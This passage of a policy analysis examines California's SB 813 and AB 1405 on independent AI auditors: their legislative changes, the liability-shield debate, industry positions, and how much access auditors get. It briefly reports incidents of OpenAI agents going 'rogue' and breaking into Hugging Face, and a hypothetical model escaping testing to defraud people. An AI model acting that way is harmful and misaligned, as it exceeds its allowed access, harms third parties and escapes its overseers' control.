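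These private regulators would have much more power than California's auditors. They could impose requirements on their clients and, if the government authorized it, collect fines.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge several ways the model could fail. If only two or three companies make a particular kind of AI, they can't support several competing regulators. A regulator that needs clients may also help them cheat. The paper cites the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX as cases where the government did too little to oversee the people doing the checks. The shortage of clients looks especially serious for frontier AI, since SB 53's strictest duties apply to only a handful of companies.

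### How Fathom made the market voluntary

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, sponsored SB 813. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that proposes and promotes it, while the legislator who introduces it is its author.

In *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, Freedman describes how Fathom arrived at its version. Fathom's polls found that 65% of voters would trust a coalition of AI companies, scholars and policy experts to develop guardrails for AI, compared with 50% who would trust the companies alone and 45% who would trust the federal government. The gap between the coalition and the companies alone is not very surprising, because the coalition included the companies plus two more trusted groups.

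Freedman also cites the American railroads, which agreed on time zones in 1883, 35 years before the federal government wrote them into law. This shows that an industry can set good rules for itself. But the parallel with AI is fairly weak, because the railroads all gained from using the same time, while an AI company can gain from skipping a safety test that its competitors carry out.

Fathom's most important change was to make the market voluntary. Hadfield and Clark would have required companies to buy regulation, but Fathom's plan let developers decide whether to seek certification. The plan therefore needed to reward those who did, and Fathom chose to offer what Freedman calls "legal clarity" in negligence lawsuits. Freedman's advisers had suggested starting with tort law, which lets people sue over injuries and damage. Every state has tort law, so a standard of care defined in California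 could influence courts elsewhere.

Hadfield evidently accepted the change. She and Freedman presented SB 813 as their joint proposal on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*.

But a voluntary market gives regulators a different incentive. In Hadfield and Clark's version, a company that finds its regulator too strict can only move to another licensed one. In Fathom's, the company can go without certification, so a certifier cannot be so strict that companies decide the reward for being certified isn't worth it.

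### What the governor's experts recommended

McNerney presents SB 813 as carrying out a main recommendation of the governor's panel of AI experts. The panel's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), makes a strong case for outside assessment but doesn't argue for or against any particular bill.

The argument for outside testing is that developers don't fully understand the risks of their own models, so disclosure alone can't reveal them all. Thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company employs. They also come from more varied backgrounds and have less reason to play down what they find. If companies had to publish their safety measures and let others verify them, the authors expect a "race to the top", since anyone could see which companies fell behind.

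Bommasani and colleagues add that companies could reduce their exposure to lawsuits by showing that they follow best practices. This resembles Fathom's bargain, but they don't propose immunity for developers. They discuss a "safe harbor" for outside researchers, because companies often forbid safety testing in their terms of service and threaten researchers with bans or legal action. In a footnote, they warn against confusing this with proposals to protect developers.

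SB 813 follows the report only in part. The report distinguishes third parties from contractors that developers hire, and describes independence from "commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers as valuable. An IVO that charges the company it assesses has such a tie. Neither law protects a researcher who tests a model without the developer's permission.

### Certification by private bodies, 2025

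The version of SB 813 first heard in committee directed the Attorney General to designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs). MROs would certify AI models and applications whose developers exercised "heightened care" to prevent injuries and property damage.

Each applicant would submit a plan explaining how it would audit products, handle dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and decide when an updated model needed a new certificate. The Attorney General would judge whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" but could not modify the plan. A designation would last three years, but the Attorney General could revoke it sooner if, for example, a certified product caused significant harm.

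The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of 29 April 2025 found several weaknesses in this arrangement. The bill set no threshold for an applicant's independence from the AI industry, and the applicant would audit its own independence. The bill also required the Attorney General to designate at least one MRO. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify and that it was one of them. Fathom therefore had a good chance of getting the powers the bill created.

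### The argument over the liability shield

A developer sued over an injury or property damage caused by an AI product would also have had a complete defense if an MRO had certified the product at the time. The only exception would have been intentional misconduct.

Supporters saw this as the reason companies would volunteer. The most detailed defense of the idea came from Dean Ball, then a Fathom fellow. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the telephone. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company just because the criminal used a phone, and Ball thinks AI developers need similar protection when customers misuse their models. People can misuse a general-purpose intelligence in almost any way, so it is hard to name a harm that its developer could not have foreseen.

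Ball also argues that lawsuits are a poor way to regulate. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries. By most estimates, only about half the money reaches the victims, compared with about 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. Ball doesn't propose to leave developers unregulated, and notes that the government heavily regulates many of the protected industries.

The committee's staff called the shield "near total immunity". In their example, a company buys a certified AI application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars then killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the developer or the company, because neither had meant to kill anyone.

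The staff objected mainly that the shield would weaken the incentive to be careful. A developer would have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required. A company using the product would be better off not looking for dangers, because evidence that it knew of them might help prove intent. MROs competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards, and the worst penalty they faced was losing their designation.

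A coalition of consumer and technology groups added that the shield would last as long as the certificate. A developer could therefore keep its protection while the MRO was withdrawing the certificate or the Attorney General was removing the MRO.

The critics had the better argument about this version of the bill. Ball's reasoning supports protecting developers when customers misuse their products, but the bill also covered products that failed in ordinary use. Ball himself says a developer should probably be liable if a model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people online. Yet the shield would still have applied if a certified model had escaped and damaged somebody's property. The critics may have overestimated how well existing law deters carelessness, though, because courts had not yet settled how negligence law applies to AI developers.

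### From immunity to evidence

At the April hearing, McNerney agreed to weaken the liability shield. The amended bill replaced the complete defense with a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer had taken due care, and it removed protection for companies that only used the product.

Under the original text, the hypothetical man whose chatbot told him that he could safely combine two drugs would have lost his case as soon as the developer produced its certificate. Under the amended text, the court would have presumed that the developer was careful until the man introduced evidence to the contrary, such as an engineer's warning that managers had ignored.

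A plaintiff suing for negligence has to prove it, so he would have needed that kind of evidence even without the presumption. The presumption would probably have made little difference at trial, although it might have ended some weak cases earlier.

SB 813 lost its liability protection in January 2026. The Senate floor analysis of 23 January does not list the protection among the bill's provisions, although an outdated cost estimate further down still mentions the presumption that had provided it.

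The remaining rule, which legislators added in July 2026, treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, had described existing law in similar terms, telling the Senate committee that courts could already consider whether a company had followed meaningful standards.

The shield had also turned consumer groups against the bill without winning over the main technology trade groups, which opposed the bill even when it offered nearly complete protection.

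Fathom had already begun to treat the liability shield as optional. Its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, written while Congress was debating a freeze on state AI laws, says that a state "could choose" to offer tort protection. The main benefit had become a seal of approval that customers would trust. In 2026, Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* still promised companies "legal clarity", but by the time SB 813 passed, the bill offered very little of it.

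### A commission, and then standards

The Senate Appropriations Committee held SB 813 in May 2025, and the bill did not move again until January 2026. McNerney's amendments of 5 January replaced the Attorney General with a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission inside the Government Operations Agency (GovOps). They also changed the bill's "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) to "independent verification organizations" (IVOs).

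The commission would have designated IVOs, kept a public list of them, compared the standards they used and advised state agencies. The IVOs would still have certified products, and could have withdrawn certificates from products that no longer met their requirements. They would also have had the power to "adopt regulations as necessary", which is unusual for a private body. Certification would not have given a developer any particular advantage in court.

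In June, McNerney rewrote the bill again, this time so that the state would set standards for AI products. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would write two kinds. A "minimum compliance standard" would set out what a system needed to comply with California law, and an "advanced safety standard" would identify systems that went substantially further. Ordinary auditors could apply the minimum standards, while IVOs, which the committee's staff called "super-auditors", would specialize in the advanced ones.

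A minimum standard for a companion chatbot might have required the suicide protocol that California law already mandates. An advanced standard would also have covered how people might misuse the chatbot, whether the company's precautions were adequate, and whether the remaining risk was appropriate for its users.

The commission would have had seven members. After the committee's amendments in July, these were:

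- two representatives of businesses that develop or use AI, one with more than 100 workers and one with fewer;
- an accountant with experience of AI assurance;
- an academic who studies AI safety;
- a representative of civil society;
- a representative of workers;
- the Attorney General or a designee.

If a separate bill had created a planned e-Safety Advisory Commission, that body would have done the work instead.

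This version also moved the program from GovOps to the new Business and Consumer Services Agency, which includes the Department of Consumer Affairs. The final bill moved it back.

On 24 August, a week before the session ended, McNerney's amendments removed the commission and the state standards. GovOps would choose the IVOs itself, with help from working groups. The California Chamber of Commerce had argued that the commission's seven members could not have the expertise to judge standards for medicine, finance, transportation and every other use of AI. That criticism was reasonable, and dropping the standards resolved it, but IVOs were left with no state definition of a safe AI product to apply.

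The enacted law therefore differs greatly from Hadfield and Clark's model. The state still selects the private experts, but it doesn't set the outcome they must achieve, and companies don't have to hire them.

| | 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the private bodies | Attorney General | State commission | State agency, using the commission's criteria | GovOps |
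| Who sets the standard for AI products | The private body | The private body | The commission | Nobody |
| What a developer could get | A certificate | A certificate | An assessment against a state standard | An assessment by the IVO's own methods |
| Benefit in a lawsuit | Complete defense, later a presumption of due care | None specified | The audit is relevant evidence | The audit is relevant evidence |

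### The votes on SB 813

Reports of the final Senate vote differ because the official record contains two totals. LegiScan, which reproduces the record, shows 37 votes to 0 in the bill's history but 39 to 0 in the roll call, with one senator absent. Two senators probably added their votes after the first count. The Assembly had passed the bill earlier the same day, 30 August 2026, by 67 votes to 6. Bauer-Kahan presented it there on McNerney's behalf.

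The earlier votes were on substantially different bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the Attorney General version 10 to 0 in April 2025, on condition that McNerney weaken the shield. The full Senate passed the first commission version 31 to 7 on 27 January 2026, just before the deadline for 2025 bills to pass their first house. Two Assembly committees then approved the version with state standards, 11 to 2 in July and 11 to 3 in August.

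Seven senators voted against SB 813 in January and none did in August. The amendments probably explain the change better than the Hugging Face incident does. By August the bill no longer created a commission or let private bodies issue certificates and regulations, so there was much less to oppose.

### AB 1405

Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405 to prepare for audits that other bills might require. Legislators had repeatedly put audit requirements in bills and then removed them. An early version of SB 53, for example, would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who could audit AI and how. New York City's hiring law had required audits without first setting such rules.

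In July 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff noted that California did not yet require any audits of the kind AB 1405 covered. The bill would therefore have had nothing to regulate until legislators passed another one.

The Assembly passed AB 1405 in June 2025, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it in August. In 2026, Bauer-Kahan and McNerney announced that they would work on their bills together, and Bauer-Kahan planned to turn AB 1405 into a fuller registry. The committee still held the bill on 1 July 2026 but released it that August, and the Legislature passed it before the session ended.

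AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) preserves the text as it stood in March 2026, before the rewrite. The main changes after that were:

| | March 2026 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors must register from | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| Covered audits | Audits that a state statute requires | Any audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law |
| Auditor takes a job with the auditee | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned only during the audit |
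| Auditee's former employee joins the audit | Banned for 12 months | Banned for 12 months if the person had a material role in the subject of the audit |
| Accountants | Same rules as everyone else | Separate path based on their profession's rules |

The most important change was to the definition of a covered audit. Under the old definition, the law would have applied to little more than the child safety audits that SB 1119 requires.

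The two-year delay is less generous to auditors than it looks, because the bill itself had lost a year in the Senate.

The rules on changing jobs became weaker but clearer. As introduced, the bill barred auditors only from moving to a company they had audited. The Assembly privacy committee added a ban on moves in the other direction in April 2025. But both bans applied to an "AI auditor", which could be a whole firm, so it was unclear whether they bound the employees who did the work. The enacted rules fix this by referring to individuals.

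The 12-month wait after an audit also had to override California's general ban on agreements that restrict where people can work. That may be one reason legislators dropped the wait.

The earlier text barred auditors from having any financial interest in the auditee other than payment for the audit, so an auditor with a few shares in a client would have had to refuse the job. The enacted rule might allow that auditor to accept, but it also covers non-financial ties.

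Legislators also reduced what auditors must file. The earlier text required auditors to submit documents supporting any claim that their methods were accurate, and to describe their procedures in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether those procedures met industry standards. The enacted text requires neither, so prospective clients will learn less from the registry.

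## Who supported the bills, who opposed them, and why?

OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 813 and AB 1405, while the main software trade associations opposed them. OpenAI belongs to the Business Software Alliance, which told McNerney on 25 August 2026 that it still opposed SB 813. OpenAI endorsed the bill 15 days later.

Opponents mostly argued about timing, and about whether California should organize the auditors before anyone had agreed on how to audit AI. Few rejected outside audits in principle.

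### Anthropic

Anthropic endorsed both bills in August 2026, the month the Legislature passed them, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*, which cites Politico.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes in an essay that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. He wanted a qualified third party to test the models for risks from cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three, and he wanted regulators to block the release of models that fell short. A framework that Anthropic published with the essay would require developers of advanced AI to hire an independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, get access to its most capable models,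 and publish a review.

SB 813 doesn't require developers to do any of this, so Anthropic endorsed a bill far weaker than the one it had described. It had also settled for less than it wanted in 2024, when it asked for changes to SB 1047, the vetoed bill that included yearly audits, and got many of them. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. In September 2025 it became the first large AI company to back SB 53, as KQED reported. Anthropic (2025) said that it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". That reasoning would also apply to the auditor bills.

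### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI announced its support for the bills on 9 September, hours before Newsom signed them. The legislature had already passed both, so the endorsement can't have influenced the votes.

Chris Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, gave its reasons in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He supported SB 813 somewhat reluctantly because he would have preferred a federal requirement. Congress could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Until it did, he thought California could help work out the rules. He described AB 1405 in one sentence and gave no separate reason for supporting it.

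Lehane also called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". Such rules would cover models based on what they can do, whereas SB 53's coverage depends on the computing power used in training and, for most duties, the developer's revenue. He wanted the national rules to include independent assessment and to cover only the handful of labs with the most capable systems. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) connects his call to the incidents in which OpenAI's agents went rogue.

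OpenAI had previously taken a very different position. In 2024 it warned that SB 1047 could hamper the industry's growth, according to the news page *California ai regulation news stories*. In August 2025, a month before SB 53 became law, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had committed to working with the federal agency, so it could have satisfied California's rules without doing anything new. Lehane also wrote that national bodies could do testing "that a state simply cannot do".

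In his 2026 statement, Lehane counted SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company lobbied against it in 2025. By 21 August 2026, OpenAI wanted California to strengthen SB 53 and require developers to monitor their models during training and testing.

Lehane says OpenAI reconsidered some bills after a recent jump in AI capabilities. That may well be true, since its own models had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. But these two bills were also much easier to support than SB 1047, because they require nothing of OpenAI. The company also had good reason to want to look responsible after the events of that summer.

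Laws that would bind OpenAI are a better test of its views, but the evidence is mixed. Lehane wrote that the company supported the Illinois law, which will require it to hire an auditor every year, and independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. But The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a dispute over a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months. OpenAI may accept audits but object to having them that often.

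### Other developers

In July 2025, the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) listed five associations as opponents of AB 1405: the Business Software Alliance, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, TechCA and TechNet. It listed no individual AI developer as a supporter or opponent.

Meta called SB 53 "a positive step" when Newsom signed it, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. To address opponents' concerns, legislators had already dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2025 analysis of the bill. Meta's praise is therefore weak evidence of its view of auditors.

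### Supporters and their interests

The California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that Fathom, SB 813's sponsor, hoped in 2025 to become one of the private certifiers the bill would have created. The bill's only other recorded supporters at the time were 21 individuals. By July 2026, various AI safety groups also supported it. Fathom could presumably still apply to become an IVO if it conducts audits, though the designation is worth much less than the power to give a developer legal immunity.

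BABL AI, an audit firm, backed AB 1405 in April 2025, and its founder, Shea Brown, testified at a hearing on the bill. Brown stressed the bill's potential to strengthen trust in AI audits (Werner 2025, *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*). The firm has audited and certified AI systems since 2018 and also sells consulting and training. A state registry could bring it customers, particularly if California later makes more audits compulsory. The firm was also supporting burdens on itself, such as a yearly fee and public filings, but an established auditor can gain from requirements that keep cheaper rivals out.

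The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, has no obvious business interest in AI auditing. Its chief executive, Rob Eleveld, told senators in July 2025 that businesses couldn't work without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). The comparison somewhat overstates the reliability of AI audits, because AI auditors have nothing like accounting's detailed rules to check against.

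TechEquity Action, another advocacy group that supported AB 1405, told the Senate committee that automated systems with error rates above 90% had affected people's access to unemployment benefits and health insurance, and that independent audits might have caught the errors. This is a good argument for auditing such systems, but the bill would not have led anyone to audit them.

### Were the bills premature?

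The Business Software Alliance objected that legislators should decide which uses of AI need an outside check, and what the check should cover, before creating institutions to oversee the people doing it. It also argued that if the state designated assessors while their methods were still developing, it might favor whichever methods already existed.

The alliance welcomed the 24 August amendments, which removed the state commission and its standards, but thought the rest of SB 813 came too early.

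The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument against AB 1405. Its witness told senators in July 2025 that a registry without clear standards would promote "inconsistent or questionable audit quality" and breed distrust, Citizen Portal reported. A coalition that included the Chamber and TechCA also complained that the bill would require audits. This was wrong, because AB 1405 regulated auditors and left audit requirements to other laws.

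The Chamber's point about quality still applies to the enacted law. Auditors don't have to pass any test of competence to register, but customers may take the registration number in an auditor's advertising as a mark of quality. Few are likely to read the state's notice that it isn't one.

The argument about the order of events is weaker, because the lack of rules for auditors was one reason legislators kept dropping audit requirements. If each has to wait for the other, California will get neither. Auditors also improve their methods by using them. In 2025 the Chamber's coalition itself proposed that the state encourage voluntary outside assessments or self-assessments before requiring any, and the enacted SB 813 is fairly close to that.

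As an alternative, the Business Software Alliance recommended requiring risk management programs and impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. In an impact assessment, a company works out what harm its system might do and how to prevent it. Companies already use both tools for privacy and cybersecurity, so they would be relatively easy to introduce. But the company would be checking itself, so American Airlines, for example, could have written an accurate impact assessment of its booking program and kept it private.

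### The fragmentation argument

The alliance opposed both bills partly because companies sell AI across state and national borders. California's criteria for assessors could come to differ from international standards, which would force companies to satisfy several sets of rules.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international AI rules, finds that they broadly agree on some matters, such as protecting whistleblowers, but already differ in whom they cover and how quickly developers must report incidents. SB 1047, for example, would have put duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power, while SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers.

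California's criteria for auditors had little to conflict with in 2026, because neither Illinois nor New York designates auditors. A serious conflict would arise if a second state designated them on different terms. An auditor might then need to qualify twice, and a developer might have to hire two auditors to examine the same model. The existing conflict is narrower. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep documents that Illinois lets developers withhold.

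OpenAI and Anthropic agree with the alliance that federal rules would be better, but they don't want the states to wait. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism", in which states converge on similar safeguards that Congress eventually adopts. Sen. Jerry McNerney said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so, according to his office. Fox-Sowell reports that Governor Pritzker gave much the same reason for signing the Illinois law.

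Reverse federalism works only if the states converge. The Massachusetts dispute is a bad sign, because two companies that both favor outside audits apparently couldn't agree on how often to have them.

### Are the laws too weak?

Consumer groups had attacked SB 813 mainly for its liability shield, and that complaint ended when legislators removed the shield. Supportive witnesses didn't claim that the bills were far-reaching. One of them, Eleveld, called AB 1405 "a good first step".

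Gizmodo was more critical, calling the laws "AI industry-approved". Its article is unreliable on the details, since it describes a commission that had been deleted from SB 813 as part of the law, but Gizmodo's suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic itself had asked for considerably more than either law requires.

Some safety advocates are wary of laws that AI companies write. In October, they said Anthropic's leaked federal bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company agreed to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

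Newsom seems to have wanted more than he had signed. Nine days later, he ordered state agencies to draw up further safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, Kuang reported.

### Do the laws favor the largest companies?

The Chamber's coalition warned in 2025 that AB 1405 would create "anti-competitive burdens". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, explained how safety rules can have this effect when he discussed OpenAI's proposals for SB 53 with Quiroz-Gutierrez. Monitoring technology, specialist staff and review committees cost a small developer far more in proportion to its size, he said, so the rules can become a "moat" that protects established companies. He added that the protections might be needed anyway. OpenAI made the same point about costs in its 2025 letter, when it asked Newsom to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies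 were "in a better position to bear".

Critics could say much the same of SB 813. A large lab can easily pay for an assessment. It can also send engineers to the working groups that help write the criteria, and later advertise an IVO's report that its smaller rivals lack. Customers may then start to require such a report.

The Business Software Alliance warned that voluntary audits could become "a de facto expectation". It was thinking mainly of lawsuits, but purchasing rules could have the same effect. Suppose a nine-person startup sells software that drafts discharge notes for hospitals, and a hospital chain starts asking vendors for a report from a state-designated IVO. SB 813 doesn't require the startup to have a report, but without one it loses the contract to a large company whose product has already been assessed.

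This is still a prediction. SB 813 doesn't make anyone buy an assessment, so a startup whose customers don't ask for one pays nothing. The criteria will bind IVOs, so a large lab can't use the working groups to write rules for its rivals' products. GovOps must also align the criteria with existing standards as far as practicable, which leaves less room for any one company's preferred methods.

The law gives startups limited protection because GovOps only has to consult them "as appropriate". A startup could qualify as one of the competing companies whose engineers join the working groups, but few startups can spare an engineer for months of meetings. Anthropic, meanwhile, already advises California on state AI projects.

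A large lab could also raise its rivals' costs indirectly. It might argue that every IVO should have highly secure computers, which would be sensible for testing frontier models. The startup in Fresno would then pay for security that its product doesn't need.

The pattern of support only partly fits the critics' claim that the laws favor large companies. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, did not welcome them. The pattern better fits a narrower claim, that the laws favor the largest frontier developers. Those developers will need yearly audits in Illinois anyway, so wider use of audits would add relatively little to their costs. Many companies that build AI into ordinary business software would have to arrange audits for the first time.

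Small companies have a better complaint about SB 1119, the chatbot law, because its child safety audits are compulsory for them too. If the auditors have to register under AB 1405, they will presumably pass on the fee. A company with 5,000 users may pay almost as much for its audit as one with 5 million. OpenAI also endorsed SB 1119, but protecting children is a sufficient reason to support the law, so the endorsement isn't good evidence of a plan to hurt competitors.

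Large auditors could also gain an advantage, because a big accounting firm can insure itself against lawsuits more easily than a 12-person lab can. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization repeated a warning that lawyers might draw auditors into lawsuits over harm caused by AI, as expert witnesses or even as co-defendants.

SB 813 may also help small companies. A hospital chain already knows Microsoft but has no particular reason to trust a nine-person company in Fresno. A good report from a respected IVO might give it a reason to.

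The first real evidence on whether the critics are right will come from GovOps's decisions in 2027, if it keeps to Newsom's timetable. The critics will have a strong case if most of the engineers in the working groups come from three or four large labs and the criteria include expensive requirements that make sense only for frontier models. It will take longer to find out whether customers treat an IVO's report as a condition of sale. The signs would be purchasing forms and insurance policies that require a report even for low-risk products, followed by small companies losing sales because they can't afford one. The critics are wrong if startups buy assessments freely and win customers with them.

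The yearly reports that IVOs must file won't settle the question, because IVOs don't have to name their clients or say how many assessments they did. GovOps could ask each IVO to disclose what it charges and how many of its clients have fewer than 50 employees.

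## What will auditors be able to see, and what will the public learn?

An auditor working under SB 813 or AB 1405 will see what the developer agrees to show it, and the public will mostly learn what the developer chooses to publish. Neither law gives an auditor the right to enter a lab, test an unreleased model or read an internal document. AB 1405 requires the auditor to send its report to the auditee, but doesn't require it to send the report to the state or the public.

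Suppose that in 2029 Larkfield Lab audits Halden, the hypothetical frontier company, for compliance with SB 53. In its framework, Halden promises to run five tests before each release and to have a named executive read the results.

### Access by contract

Larkfield and Halden have to agree on access before the work starts, and Larkfield will have few examples to copy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that developers and outside assessors usually negotiate one-off, confidential contracts, though some public examples had begun to appear. OpenAI has released excerpts from its testing agreements, and a forum of AI evaluators has written a minimum standard, AEF-1, which calls for evaluators to have enough technical access for the assessment they are doing.

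Larkfield would want a list of the documents and staff it can consult, a quick way to settle disputes, and the right to widen its inquiry if it finds something worrying. Halden might accept the first two but refuse the third. If the scope is narrow, a company can technically keep its promises while the auditor never examines its most serious risks.

In financial auditing, a company that withholds evidence without good reason can expect its auditor to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to similarly count withheld evidence against a company. Under AB 1405, Larkfield only has to record that the evidence was missing. It may conclude that Halden is hiding something, but an auditor hoping for another contract has a reason not to write that down. Larkfield's best argument for access is that a long list of refusals would make the report much less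 useful to Halden, which presumably wants to show it to customers.

### What each kind of access can support

Researchers sort access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only question the model and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access is complete, including the weights and the ability to retrain the model. Brundage and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, logs, documents and other company records.

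The table gives examples of claims that Larkfield could make with each kind of access.

| Access | A claim it can support | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The filter let through this dangerous answer | What the model can do without the filter |
| Pre-release versions, with and without filters | In three weeks of testing, we found no sign that the model could plan a novel cyberattack | Abilities that the tests failed to bring out |
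| The model's internals | The model we tested appears to be the one customers use | Whether Halden followed its own procedures |
| Training and computing records | The records show no large training run that Halden failed to declare | Runs that are missing from the records |
| Test logs, decision records and incident reports | Halden has records of four of the five tests | Whether staff worked the way the documents describe |
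| Staff interviews | The executive could explain the results and why she approved the release | Whether she was telling the truth |

Showing that something went wrong takes much less access than showing that nothing did. A customer with a free account can prove that Halden's filter sometimes fails. But Larkfield needs a version without the filter to support a claim that the model can't help build a weapon, because a model that refuses may still be able to help. The model's written reasoning also helps evaluators tell refusal from inability.

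Evaluators also need time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). With more than 20 working days, evaluators could design tests for the particular model and rerun any that gave odd results. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, but that white-box access may be appropriate when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

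More access to the model doesn't necessarily improve a compliance audit. Larkfield could study Halden's weights for a year without learning whether the executive read the test results. To find that out, it needs emails, meeting notes and an interview. These are technically easy to provide, but Halden's lawyers may worry more about them than about a request to test the model.

The documents Larkfield needs also depend on what it is checking. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks. Two companies, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews by then. Larkfield's audit of Halden is a compliance review, so if Halden's five tests are too easy, Larkfield might notice, but it would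 need a wider contract to investigate.

### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage was OpenAI's policy chief before he founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of frontier AI. He and his coauthors propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. Some of the coauthors work for groups that could win auditing contracts, including METR and Apollo Research. Brundage and his coauthors are nonetheless fairly blunt about how little the lowest level can establish.

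**Level 1** takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor tests several versions of one system, reads a limited set of internal documents and otherwise relies on what the company says. Larkfield could find that Halden's policy requires five tests but its paperwork lists only four. If the paperwork listed five but Halden had run only four, Larkfield would probably miss the skipped test. Fortune (2026) compared this level to the outside evaluations that AI labs already used.

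**Level 2** takes months. The auditor gets gray-box access, decision records and interviews across several departments, and repeats a sample of the company's tests. Larkfield could now say from its own evidence that Halden followed its release procedure for the March model. It would still have to assume that the sample was typical and that Halden wasn't deceiving it.

At **Level 3**, the auditor works with the company for several years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything. The auditor watches major decisions as the company makes them, and could report that Halden had no undeclared training runs above a certain size.

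**Level 4** is meant to be reliable even if the company tries hard to cheat. Auditors would need surprise inspections and tamper-evident records from the computing hardware. The January 2026 paper compares this to verifying an arms control treaty and describes it as infeasible at the time.

They recommended Level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. For most of the promises in an SB 53 framework, Level 2 looks like the lowest level worth paying for. A Level 1 audit mostly compares the company's documents with one another, and these can be consistent even if the company is careless.

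Brundage and colleagues also warn of "portfolio blindness," where an audit can be right about one model but misleading about the company. For example, a flawless audit of the models OpenAI sold would have missed the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Audits also go out of date. If Halden loosens a filter or gives its model a new tool in April, a report on the March release may no longer describe what customers use.

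AB 1405 doesn't require auditors to state a level of assurance. A report's scope and limitations sections contain much of the same information, but a hospital manager comparing two reports would find a standard scale easier to use. GovOps could ask applicants for IVO designation to adopt such a scale.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what access an outside assessor could get in 2026 from a fairly cooperative developer. METR judged whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions about risk, so the reviews aren't compliance audits. But access works in much the same way in both, and METR described its own access unusually well.

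In one section of a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR began its review of that section on 6 March and delivered it on 27 April, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. It also left out the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons.

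Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that no participant thought it could.

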